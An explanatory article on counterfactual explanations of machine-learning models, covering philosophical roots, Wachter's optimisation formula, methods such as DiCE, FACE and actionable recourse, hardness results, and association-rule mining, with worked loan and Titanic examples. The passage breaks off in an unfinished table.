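# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models: how they are made and what they establish

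## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model's output?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give a different, specified output. In the usual example, a bank uses a model to assess a loan application, refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and tells the applicant that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made this form of explanation popular with a statement like this one. Many methods now produce such statements automatically. The benchmark *CEL* (2026) compares fourteen of them on eighteen datasets, and none does best on every measure.

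### Classifiers and the decision boundary

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take features such as income or age as inputs and output one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines an instance as a choice of one value for every feature, and a classifier as a function that assigns a class to every possible instance. Developers rarely write that function by hand. They collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the outputs match the labels reasonably well. The finished model reflects which values occurred together in the records.

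Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. The threshold can depend on more than the prediction. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a lender may accept someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so refusing credit is different from predicting default.

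Consider an applicant with an income of £30,000, a debt of £10,000 and two years in the current job. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic visible, that the bank's classifier is a single line, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = income − debt + 5 × years in the job; approve if the score is 45 or more.

The applicant scores 30 − 10 + 10 = 30, and the bank refuses the loan. With an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, the score would be 45, which is just enough for approval. So the counterfactual explanation "if your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan" is true of this classifier. It is equally true that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had spent five years in the job, or had an income of £35,000 and no debt. Paying off the debt alone would not have been enough, since it would only have raised the score to 40.

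A one-line rule needs no explanation because anyone can read it, but real classifiers are much harder to read. Wachter and colleagues trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even it had 941 weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million. A single weight seldom means anything by itself, and a loan applicant would learn nothing from a printout of all of them. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because anyone who can enter an input and read the output can check it.

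Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a prediction differently, by giving each feature a score for how much it contributed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that an applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features still does not know whether changing either one, or both, would have led to a different decision.

The income sentence applies only to this applicant, with this debt and this time in the job. Someone else with an income of £45,000, two years in the job and a debt of £30,000 scores 25 and is refused. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish a weaker requirement, that putting the new values into the original case changes the class, from a stronger one, that every case with the new values falls outside the original class. They prove that no method can meet the stronger requirement for every classifier and every case while using only values that the original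 case lacked. They also describe five types of counterfactual, some of which concern what was necessary for the decision ("had this not been so, the decision would have been different") and some what would suffice to change it. Nearly all existing methods produce only one type, which gives new values that would suffice to change the decision in one individual case. The applicant's income of £30,000 was not necessary for the refusal in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, since an income of £31,000 would also have led to a refusal.

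### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers were long wary of statements about what would have happened, because such statements refer to possibilities that never became actual. David Lewis gave the best-known treatment in 1973. He ordered possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), his account holds that if A is possible, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

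An example from the same entry shows how the ordering works. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. To judge what would have happened if she had not cracked it, we compare worlds in which she doesn't. One matches actual history until just before eight, when one small breach of the laws of nature (Lewis called it a "miracle") stops her. Everything then runs normally, and she eats no egg. In another, she never cracks the egg, but the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and her memory of cracking it all appear afterwards. That world needs a separate miracle for each trace, so it is further from the actual world, and we conclude that she would not have eaten the egg.

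Lewis then built a theory of causation on such statements. One event depends causally on another, distinct event if it would not have occurred without the other. The events must be distinct because writing "Larry" depends on writing "rr", which is part of it, but is not caused by it. An event can also have a cause that it does not depend on. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The first assassin kills the dictator, who would have died even without him. Lewis dealt with this case by allowing causation to run along a chain of dependence, here from the shot to the bullet in flight to the death. Decades of further examples have nevertheless cast doubt on any simple definition of causation by counterfactuals, and the most popular approach today uses structural equations, which are discussed below.

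Counterfactual explanation also draws on philosophical work on why-questions. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton observes that many of these questions have the form "why this rather than that?". The "that" is the foil, and a different foil calls for a different answer. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India has a famine and other countries do not. Lewis had proposed that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. For example, Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still satisfy Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. On Lipton's own account,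 the explanation has to be a difference between the two cases, typically a cause in one with no counterpart in the other.

People who ask "why?" usually leave the foil unstated. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied that that was where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. In the paper's experiment, 200 people read fifteen short scenes. One group chose which alternative a person asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best matched the choice of foil, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.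 Similarly, an applicant refused a loan may want to know why the bank refused rather than approved, or why it refused them when a colleague on the same pay got a loan. A counterfactual explanation fixes the foil in advance by specifying another output, which may not be the alternative the applicant has in mind.

According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), counterfactual explanations entered machine learning in 2014, when Martens and Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by listing the words whose removal would have changed the label. Wachter and colleagues later applied the idea to tabular data and gave it a general form: the model returned a certain output because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different output if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed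 the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which applies Lewis's idea of the closest possible world to the model's inputs.

They wrote with European data protection law in mind and gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help a person understand why a decision was made, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result under the current model. An explanation can serve one aim without serving the others. An applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly can contest the refusal once the explanation cites income, and doesn't need advice on earning more. The last aim requires a change that the applicant can actually make.

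Wachter and colleagues point out that a statement about what a belief depends on can be true even if we don't know what causes what. For example, if someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, the trust would disappear without the star sign, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. They say the same applies to a model's output. They add that their procedure resembles the "mini-surgeries" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl more than Lewis's miracles, since it sets some variables to new values directly.

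### Interventions and Pearl's three levels

Pearl's surgeries operate on a structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model accounts for;
- for each variable in V, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its background influences, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes;
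- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions alone. This differs from observing that X = x. For example, let X be the sum of two dice and Y the difference between them. A player who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference is certainly 0. If somebody instead overwrites the sum with a 2, whatever the dice show, this doesn't affect the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

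Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with an invented population in which a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have in this example. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die.

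The first level, association, concerns what one observation indicates about another. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to help.

The second level, intervention, is about what would happen if someone acted. If doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. So the drug does harm on average. It looked good because most of the people who received it had resistance.

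The third level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. For example, we can ask whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. We can calculate from the functions and the probabilities that the chance is about 2%, because nearly everyone who died untreated lacked resistance. No experiment could settle the question, since nobody can go back and treat the same patient.

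Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher level. This matters for classifiers because they usually learn from observational records. A bank's files may show that people with higher incomes repaid more often, without showing how a rise in income would affect anyone's ability to repay.

The classifier is much easier to study. Anyone with access to it can change an input, run it again and see the result, which is why Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider the causes of a computer system's decisions easier to establish than the causes of natural phenomena. They also note that the result need not reveal causes outside the system. Researchers in causal inference and researchers who explain models therefore use "counterfactual" in rather different ways. In causal inference, as Shmueli and colleagues describe it, the researcher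 chooses a change, such as giving a new medicine, and estimates its unknown outcome, usually as an average over a group. A counterfactual explanation starts from a given outcome, such as approval of a loan, and identifies a change that would produce it for one individual.

### Four questions

The applicant now reads: "If your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan." A reader could easily take this as the answer to any of four questions.

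1. Which change of input flips the output? This is the question that the sentence does answer. Entering 45 in place of 30 and running the classifier again is a complete test.

2. What caused the output inside the model? Income did, in part, but so did the debt, which took ten points off the score, and the short time in the job. The sentence mentions neither. Wachter and colleagues give the same warning about race: an explanation that changes a person's race shows that the output depended on race, while one that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. How much causal knowledge of the model the sentence conveys is a matter of dispute among philosophers.

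3. What causes what in the world? The sentence gives no reason to think that a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. Perhaps steady health accounts for both good pay and regular repayments in the bank's records. The classifier would return the same outputs either way.

4. What can the applicant do? The sentence holds debt and time in the job fixed, and life may not. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays £45,000. The years in the job drop to zero, the score is 45 − 10 + 0 = 35, and the bank refuses again.

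## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

Most methods keep the classifier fixed and search for an input that gets the other output and differs as little as possible from the original. Wachter and colleagues wrote this search as a formula with two terms. According to *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023), most later methods change those terms or add new ones.

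### The formula

Call the original input x, the changed input x′, the model's score for the changed input f(x′), and the target score y′. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target. It is zero when the score equals y′ and grows with the square of the miss. The second term, d, is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much a miss matters compared with a large change. If λ is small, the best option may be to leave the input alone and accept the miss, so the program solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target. (Many later papers multiply the distance by λ instead, and a larger λ then favours smaller changes.)

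For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature typically varies. Suppose five people in the data earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000. The MAD is the median of these differences, £10,000. The £200,000 income hardly affects it, but would greatly increase the standard deviation. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD puts pounds and years on a common scale, and a given change counts for less if the feature varies a lot between people.

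To find the minimum, the program can use the same procedure that trains a neural network, except that it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input step by step. The search can get stuck at an input that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The procedure also needs a score that changes smoothly with the input. A decision tree's output jumps from one value to another, so programs that explain trees need a different kind of search. For example, they can make random changes to a set of candidate inputs, keep the best ones and repeat. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes another method, CFNOW, which first finds any input that changes the class, however far from the original, and then improves on it.

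### The loan application worked through

Take the applicant from the first section again, who has an income of £30,000, a debt of £10,000 and two years in the job. Suppose this time that the bank's classifier gives debt more weight than income. With money in units of £10,000:

score = 0.4 × income + 0.2 × years in the job − 0.6 × debt; approve if the score is 1.6 or more.

The applicant scores 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, which is 0.6 too low. Any one of three changes would make up the difference. Suppose the MADs in the bank's records are 1 for income, 0.5 for debt and 1.5 for years in the job.

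| Change | Gain in score | Distance | Distance if the MAD of debt were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from £30,000 to £45,000 | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 | 1.5 / 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Debt from £10,000 to nothing | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 |
| Years in the job from two to five | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 3 / 1.5 = 2 | 2 |

The income change has the smallest distance, so the applicant reads, "If your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan." No combination of changes has a smaller distance, because one unit of distance adds 0.4 to the score when applied to income but only 0.3 when applied to debt or years. This is why a distance that adds up the changes tends to produce short explanations. If the formula squared each change before adding, spreading the change across all three features would give a smaller distance. The explanation would then list an income of roughly £37,100, a debt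 of £7,400 and 2.8 years in the job.

The result depends on λ. With λ at 1, the minimum is at the original values. With λ at 10, it is at an income of about £41,900, and with λ at 100, about £44,700. As λ increases, the result approaches £45,000 from below without reaching it, so a program should aim slightly past the threshold or check the result before reporting it.

Now suppose that debts in the bank's records vary more, so that the MAD of debt is 1. Paying off the debt becomes the nearest change, and the applicant is told, "If you had had no debt, the bank would have approved the loan." The classifier, the applicant and the refusal have not changed, and both explanations are true. The one the applicant receives depends on how much other people's debts vary, which matters to anyone who wants to use the explanation to dispute the decision.

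Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their law-school network, whose three features are a student's earlier grade average, entrance-test score and race. They searched for feature values that would have given each student an average prediction. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, had a prediction slightly above average. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the test score fell to 34. The squared distance also produced impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values like 0.9 and −1.0, so the researchers ran it once with each permitted value and kept the nearer result.

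### Four criteria, and a conflict between them

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations mainly by four criteria:

- Validity: the changed input really gets the other output from the model.
- Minimality: the changed input is as close to the original as a valid one can be, under a stated distance.
- Plausibility: the changed input resembles cases that occur in the data.
- Actionability: the person could bring the change about. Nobody can become younger, for example, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

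An explanation can be plausible without being actionable. If it changes a 40-year-old applicant's age to 25, the result may resemble many people in the bank's records, but the applicant cannot become younger.

Minimality and plausibility can conflict. Suppose nobody in the bank's records earns more than £40,000 with less than three years in the job, while many people earn £40,000 after three years. The nearest valid input for our applicant, an income of £45,000 after two years, then resembles no one in the records. An income of £40,000 after three years is both valid (1.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.6) and plausible, but its distance is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 rather than 1.5. The method's designer therefore has to decide which criterion matters more.

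### What later methods added

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extend the search to several counterfactuals at once, reasoning that an applicant who sees several alternatives is more likely to find a usable one. Their method, DiCE, searches for the set of changed inputs that minimises the average penalty for missing the target, plus half the average distance from the original, minus a measure of diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1, and about 0.94 if D is 3. For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of the matrix of pairwise similarities, 1/(1 + D).

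DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with one that disappears once the score is safely past the threshold. If a classifier approves anyone with a score above 0.5, aiming for a score of 1 leads to needlessly large changes. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the class stays changed, which leaves fewer changed features to report.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, credit risk, loans and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. Restarting the search from random points worked less well, and on the bail data most of the ten results were duplicates or invalid. Making DiCE's counterfactuals diverse also put them further from the original inputs. Some were useless as advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual with a predicted income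 above $50,000 was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can prevent such results by fixing some features or limiting their range. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) later found that models trained on the original data performed notably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals, which suggests that not all of them were valid for those models.

FACE is a method that puts plausibility first. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object that the nearest valid input may lie in a part of the data where there are hardly any cases. Classifiers tend to be less reliable there, so a person who made the change and got the loan might be at high risk of defaulting on it. FACE only returns cases that exist in the data, and it also looks for a gradual route to them. It works as follows:

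1. Treat every record as a point, and link the points that are close together.
2. Delete links that stand for impossible changes, such as a fall in age.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a factor that grows as the data around its midpoint become sparser.
4. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that has enough similar records around it.

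The last step uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. On images of handwritten digits, FACE's path from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros. In loan data, however, the records along a path usually belong to different people, so the path shows that people exist at every stage but not that anyone has moved from one to the next.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that a person could make. They study linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the loan example does. For each feature, they list the permitted changes: none for age, only increases for education, and a range of amounts for income. Each listed change has a variable that is 1 if the change is chosen and 0 if it is not. At most one change can be chosen per feature, and the chosen changes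 must together lift the score over the threshold. This is an integer program, a type of problem for which efficient software exists. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find the smallest permitted change or prove that there was none.

Suppose our applicant can't raise their income above £35,000, reduce the debt below £5,000 or wait longer in the job. The highest score they can reach is 1.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.5, so no permitted change leads to approval. A search that failed to find a counterfactual would not have proved this, because it could have missed one.

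When the program finds a solution, it can exclude that combination of features and solve again, which gives a list of alternatives that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. One person who was denied credit under their model could have obtained it either by making a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing or by having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

The same program can check a model before anyone uses it. Ustun and colleagues ran it on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, with models that used different numbers of features. Using fewer features hardly affected accuracy, but it left some people with no way to get approved, because the models relied on whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out people under 35. To get approved, the typical young adult whom this model refused would have had to move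 at least 66 percentiles on some feature, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. For non-linear classifiers, the method can use a linear approximation around the applicant, but it then cannot prove that the applicant has no way to get approved.

Some classifiers use thousands of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one person. Ramon and Martens, in the University of Antwerp's *Explaining predictive models*, imagine a model that uses location data to tell tourists from residents of New York. Anna has visited 85 of 50,000 possible places, and the model classifies her as a tourist. If she had visited neither Times Square nor Dumbo, it would have classified her as a resident. Removing only one of these visits would not have changed the classification. Such an explanation, called an evidence counterfactual, only removes features that are present.

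Even so, 85 places have about 4 × 10²⁵ subsets, far too many to check. One strategy is to start with the removals that lower the score most. This is slow when many places must be removed, and the choice is arbitrary when no single removal changes the score. LIME-C avoids this by using LIME to rank the places by importance, then removing them in that order until the class changes.

For text and images, a counterfactual can be easy to understand. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give two examples. The sentence "The movie is not that bad" changes from positive to negative when "not" is removed, and a handwritten 3 has a similar-looking 8 as its counterfactual. But the basic search rarely finds such an 8. Wachter and colleagues point out that the search is essentially the procedure researchers use to fool image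 classifiers. It makes tiny changes to many pixels, and these change the label. The resulting image is a valid counterfactual and very close to the original, but it explains nothing to a person who can't see the difference. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images fall just outside the range of real images.

Generative models offer a way around this problem. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. A method called REVISE, which Altmeyer and colleagues include in their software, changes these numbers instead of the pixels. At each step, the program rebuilds an image and gives it to the classifier, continuing until the label changes. Because the autoencoder has learned to produce images like those in its training data, the result is more likely to look like a real digit, though how plausible it is depends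 on how well the autoencoder has learned. The approach also works for tabular data. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines an autoencoder with limits that users specify and others that the program derives from the data by causal inference.

### How hard it is to find the nearest one

None of this guarantees that a program will find the nearest counterfactual in a reasonable time. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect the proven results on this question in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Many of these results are proofs that a problem is NP-hard. If an NP-hard problem had an algorithm whose running time grew only as a power of the problem's size, then so would a large family of problems that are widely believed to have no such algorithm (the assumption that P ≠ NP).

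Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for single decision trees and for linear classifiers, such as the one in the loan example, where comparing a few ratios was enough. It is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, even if each model is linear. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem hard for a single linear classifier too, if the plausibility test is a neural network.

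Finding a counterfactual that is nearly as good as the best can also be hard. Artelt and colleagues consider the weighted sum of the miss and the distance, as in Wachter's formula. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum for neural networks with one hidden layer, for sums of decision trees, or for models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours. The proofs turn a hard logic puzzle into a counterfactual search, so any fast algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzle fast.

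These results concern the worst case, and the new proofs assume features with only two values, such as yes and no. Much less is known about continuous features such as income. In practice, programs often find useful explanations without any guarantee, and Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers aim for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of the best ones.

Amgoud and Cooper studied classifiers that can be written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. Testing whether a given set of new values changes the class takes a single run of the classifier, but testing whether any closer input would also change it is, in general, among the hardest problems of its kind. A bank that uses a neural network can therefore easily show that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, but it may be unable to show that no smaller change would have been enough.

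### Demands that no method can meet together

Some combinations of demands are impossible however much computing power is available. Amgoud and Cooper state nine demands as axioms and prove that seven combinations of them can't all hold. Suppose that a method must give at least one explanation for every classifier and every case, and that an empty explanation doesn't count. Then it can't also do any of the following:

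- cite only values that every case in the class shares;
- cite only values that the case already has, and guarantee that replacing them with any others would change the class;
- cite only values that the case lacks, and guarantee that every case with those values is in a different class;
- cite only values that the case has and also only values that it lacks;
- cite only values that the case has, and change the class by inserting those values into it;
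- give every case in a class the same explanation, and cite only values that each case has;
- give every case in a class the same explanation, and cite only values that each case lacks.

The fourth and fifth follow from the definitions, since inserting a case's own values changes nothing. The others depend on the classifier. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a model recommends the beach, the mountains or the cinema according to the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It recommends the beach exactly when the weather is hot, so "if it had not been hot" explains every beach recommendation. But it recommends the cinema both on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading and on a mild day for one who likes skiing. These cases have no value in common, so no explanation that cites the friend's actual circumstances could cover both. Similarly, a bank can't promise every refused applicant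 the same explanation and also promise that it will always refer to their own circumstances.

Nearly all existing methods give up the guarantees about other cases. If a method's explanations must also be actionable, it may not always be able to provide one. For example, the applicant who can't earn more than £35,000 or reduce the debt below £5,000 has no actionable counterfactual.

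## How does association-rule mining produce explanations?

Association-rule mining counts which values occur together across a whole table of records, whereas the methods in the previous section search for a changed version of one person's input. According to Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, the problem was first described in 1993 for shopping baskets, where a typical rule might be that customers who buy bread and butter usually also buy milk. If one column holds a decision, such as "approve" or "refuse", the rules can serve as explanations of it. Two rules with different decisions can be combined into something close to a counterfactual explanation.

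### Counting with Apriori

An itemset is a set of values that can occur together in a record, such as {high income, low debt}. An association rule X → Y links two itemsets with no values in common, and three numbers describe it:

- Support is the share of all records that contain both X and Y.
- Confidence is the share of the records with X that also contain Y.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all records that contain Y. A lift of 1 means that Y is no more common among records with X than in general.

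The table lists eight past customers of a bank. The last column gives the output of an invented model that approves exactly those customers with both high income and low debt.

| Customer | High income | Low debt | Long in the job | Repaid | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |
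| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | refuse |

The best-known way to find the rules is the Apriori algorithm, which Agrawal and Srikant published in 1994. The user sets a minimum support, here three records out of eight. Leaving the model's output aside for now and treating each "yes" as an item, the algorithm works upwards from small itemsets:

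1. It counts single items. High income occurs five times, low debt five, long in the job four and repaid five, so it keeps all of them.
2. It counts pairs. Income with repaid occurs four times, while income with debt, debt with repaid, and job with repaid occur three times each. Income with job and debt with job occur only twice, so it drops them.
3. It counts a set of three only if every pair inside it has survived. The only such set is {high income, low debt, repaid}, which occurs three times.
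4. It splits the surviving sets into rules and keeps those with enough confidence.

The algorithm can skip the other sets without missing any frequent itemset. A record that contains an itemset also contains all its parts, so adding an item can never raise the support. Here the algorithm skips only four of the 15 possible itemsets, but a table with 100 items has about 10³⁰ possible itemsets, far too many to count the support of each.

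Three of the four rules about repayment look useful. Four out of five customers with a high income repaid, a confidence of 80%, and all customers with both a high income and a low debt repaid. The rule "low debt → repaid" shows why lift matters. Its confidence is 60%, but 62.5% of all customers repaid. Its lift is therefore 0.96, which means that customers with a low debt repaid slightly less often than customers in general.

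### Rules about records and rules about a model

None of these rules says anything about the bank's model, because the algorithm never looked at the model's output. The difference shows up when the last column takes the place of "repaid":

| Rule begins with | Confidence (lift) for "repaid" | Confidence (lift) for "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% (1.28) | 60% (1.60) |
| Low debt | 60% (0.96) | 60% (1.60) |
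| Long in the job | 75% (1.20) | 25% (0.67) |
| High income and low debt | 100% (1.60) | 100% (2.67) |

The model approved only one of the four customers who had been in their jobs for a long time. But a customer who read the rule "long in the job → repaid" as an explanation of the bank's decisions would conclude that staying in a job helps to get approved.

Even rules mined from the model's outputs can include features the model doesn't use. Of the four customers with a short time in the job, the model approved two, so the rule "short time in the job → approve" has a lift of 1.33, although the model ignores time in the job. The rule correctly describes the eight outputs, but it arises because two customers with a short time in the job happened to have a high income and a low debt. To find out whether the model uses a feature, one has to change that feature, run the model again and compare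 the outputs.

### Action rules and the *Titanic*

An action rule combines two association rules with different outcomes into a statement about change. Sýkora and Kliegr (2020), in *Action Rules*, present a Python program that finds such rules. The user chooses the outcome column and the desired outcome, and then divides the features into stable ones, which have to stay the same, and flexible ones, which may change. The program proceeds as follows:

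1. It mines rules that predict the outcome, using Apriori.
2. It separates the rules for the desired outcome from the rules for any other outcome.
3. It pairs every rule for an undesired outcome with every rule for the desired one.
4. It keeps a pair if both rules mention the same features, with equal values for the stable features and different values for the flexible ones.

A looser version also accepts pairs in which one rule leaves a feature out. On data about the passengers of the *Titanic*, it found 2,443 action rules, while the strict version found 105, but it took more than a hundred times as long.

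One of Sýkora and Kliegr's examples pairs these two rules:

- female, boarded at Southampton, third class → died (support 10%, confidence 55%);
- female, boarded at Cherbourg, first class → survived (support 6%, confidence 86%).

Sex is stable, while port and class are flexible. The resulting action rule is that for a woman, changing the port from Southampton to Cherbourg and the class from third to first changes the outcome from death to survival. Sýkora and Kliegr define the support of an action rule as the smaller of the two supports, which is 6% here. They define its confidence as the product of the two confidences, which is 0.55 × 0.86, or about 47%. (The paper prints a support of 5% and a confidence of 58% in one place and 59% in another, which do not follow from these definitions.)

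If we pick one woman at random from each group, 47% is the chance that the woman from Southampton died and the woman from Cherbourg survived. It isn't the chance that a third-class passenger would have lived if she had boarded elsewhere with a better ticket, because the two rules describe different women, and nobody in the data changed port or class.

Sýkora and Kliegr nevertheless interpret the rule to mean that these women would have had a better chance if they had boarded at Cherbourg and paid for first class. The part about Cherbourg is hard to believe, since both groups of passengers ended up on the same ship. A more likely explanation is that the port was associated with wealth and so with class. Suppose that 90% of first-class women and 50% of third-class women survived, wherever they boarded, and that there were no other classes. If 60% of the women from Cherbourg travelled first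 class but only 20% of those from Southampton did, then 74% of the Cherbourg women and 58% of the Southampton women survived. The gap is 16 percentage points, although the port made no difference to anyone's chance of survival. Wealth could also explain differences between the ports within a class if, for example, richer passengers had better cabins.

The program cannot make this distinction. Sýkora and Kliegr define "uplift" as the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without it. For one third-class passenger, the program lists an uplift of 3% for a change to first class, and 6% for a change to first class together with boarding at Cherbourg. A reader could easily conclude that boarding at Cherbourg doubles the benefit.

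The program also relies on the user to say which features are flexible. In an example with data about hearing disorders, several of its rules change a patient's history of noise exposure from true to false, a change that no patient can make.

Sýkora and Kliegr suggest that action rules can serve either as recommendations or as counterfactual explanations of the class assigned to a case. In the *Titanic* data, that class is what happened to the passenger, so there is no model to explain. If the outcome column instead holds a model's outputs, anyone with access to the model can check the rule. In the table of eight customers, the rules "high income, high debt → refuse" and "high income, low debt → approve" combine into an action rule that changes high debt to low. Running the model again with low debt for customers 4 and 8 confirms that it would approve both.

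### Finding rules for one model

Most of the later methods therefore mine a model's outputs, and some also use its internal structure. Boström and colleagues explain random forests, which consist of many decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree puts a case through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that assigns a class. The tests along one path, together with the class, form an itemset, so Apriori-style mining can find combinations of tests that recur across the forest.

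The mined rules depend on what counts as one record. If every path counts once, a path that only a few training cases follow has as much weight as one that hundreds follow. Boström and colleagues therefore also tried counting a path once for every training case that follows it. In two other versions, each training case gives a single itemset, which merges its paths through the trees and includes the class the whole forest predicts. One version uses all the trees, and the other uses only the trees whose predictions match the forest's.

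They tested all four versions on eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees. They counted a prediction as unexplained if no rule applied to the case, and as a disagreement if any applicable rule gave a different class from the forest's. The rules explained most predictions and largely agreed with the forest. No version was clearly best, but they needed very different amounts of computing.

Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine (2019), in *LoRMIkA*, mine rules around a single case. Their program selects similar cases from the training data, creates more by mixing the values of existing ones, and uses the model to classify them all. It then searches for the best rules with an algorithm called OPUS instead of Apriori. They object that Apriori's minimum support removes rare combinations, however informative, and that users have to find a threshold that gives a manageable number of rules by trial and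 error. OPUS returns a chosen number of rules that score highest on the user's preferred measure, such as confidence or lift.

LoRMIkA sorts the rules by whether they fit the case and whether they agree with the model's output for it. One example concerns a defendant whom a random forest rated as highly likely to reoffend, with a probability of 65%:

| | Same output as the defendant's | Other output |
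|---|---|---|
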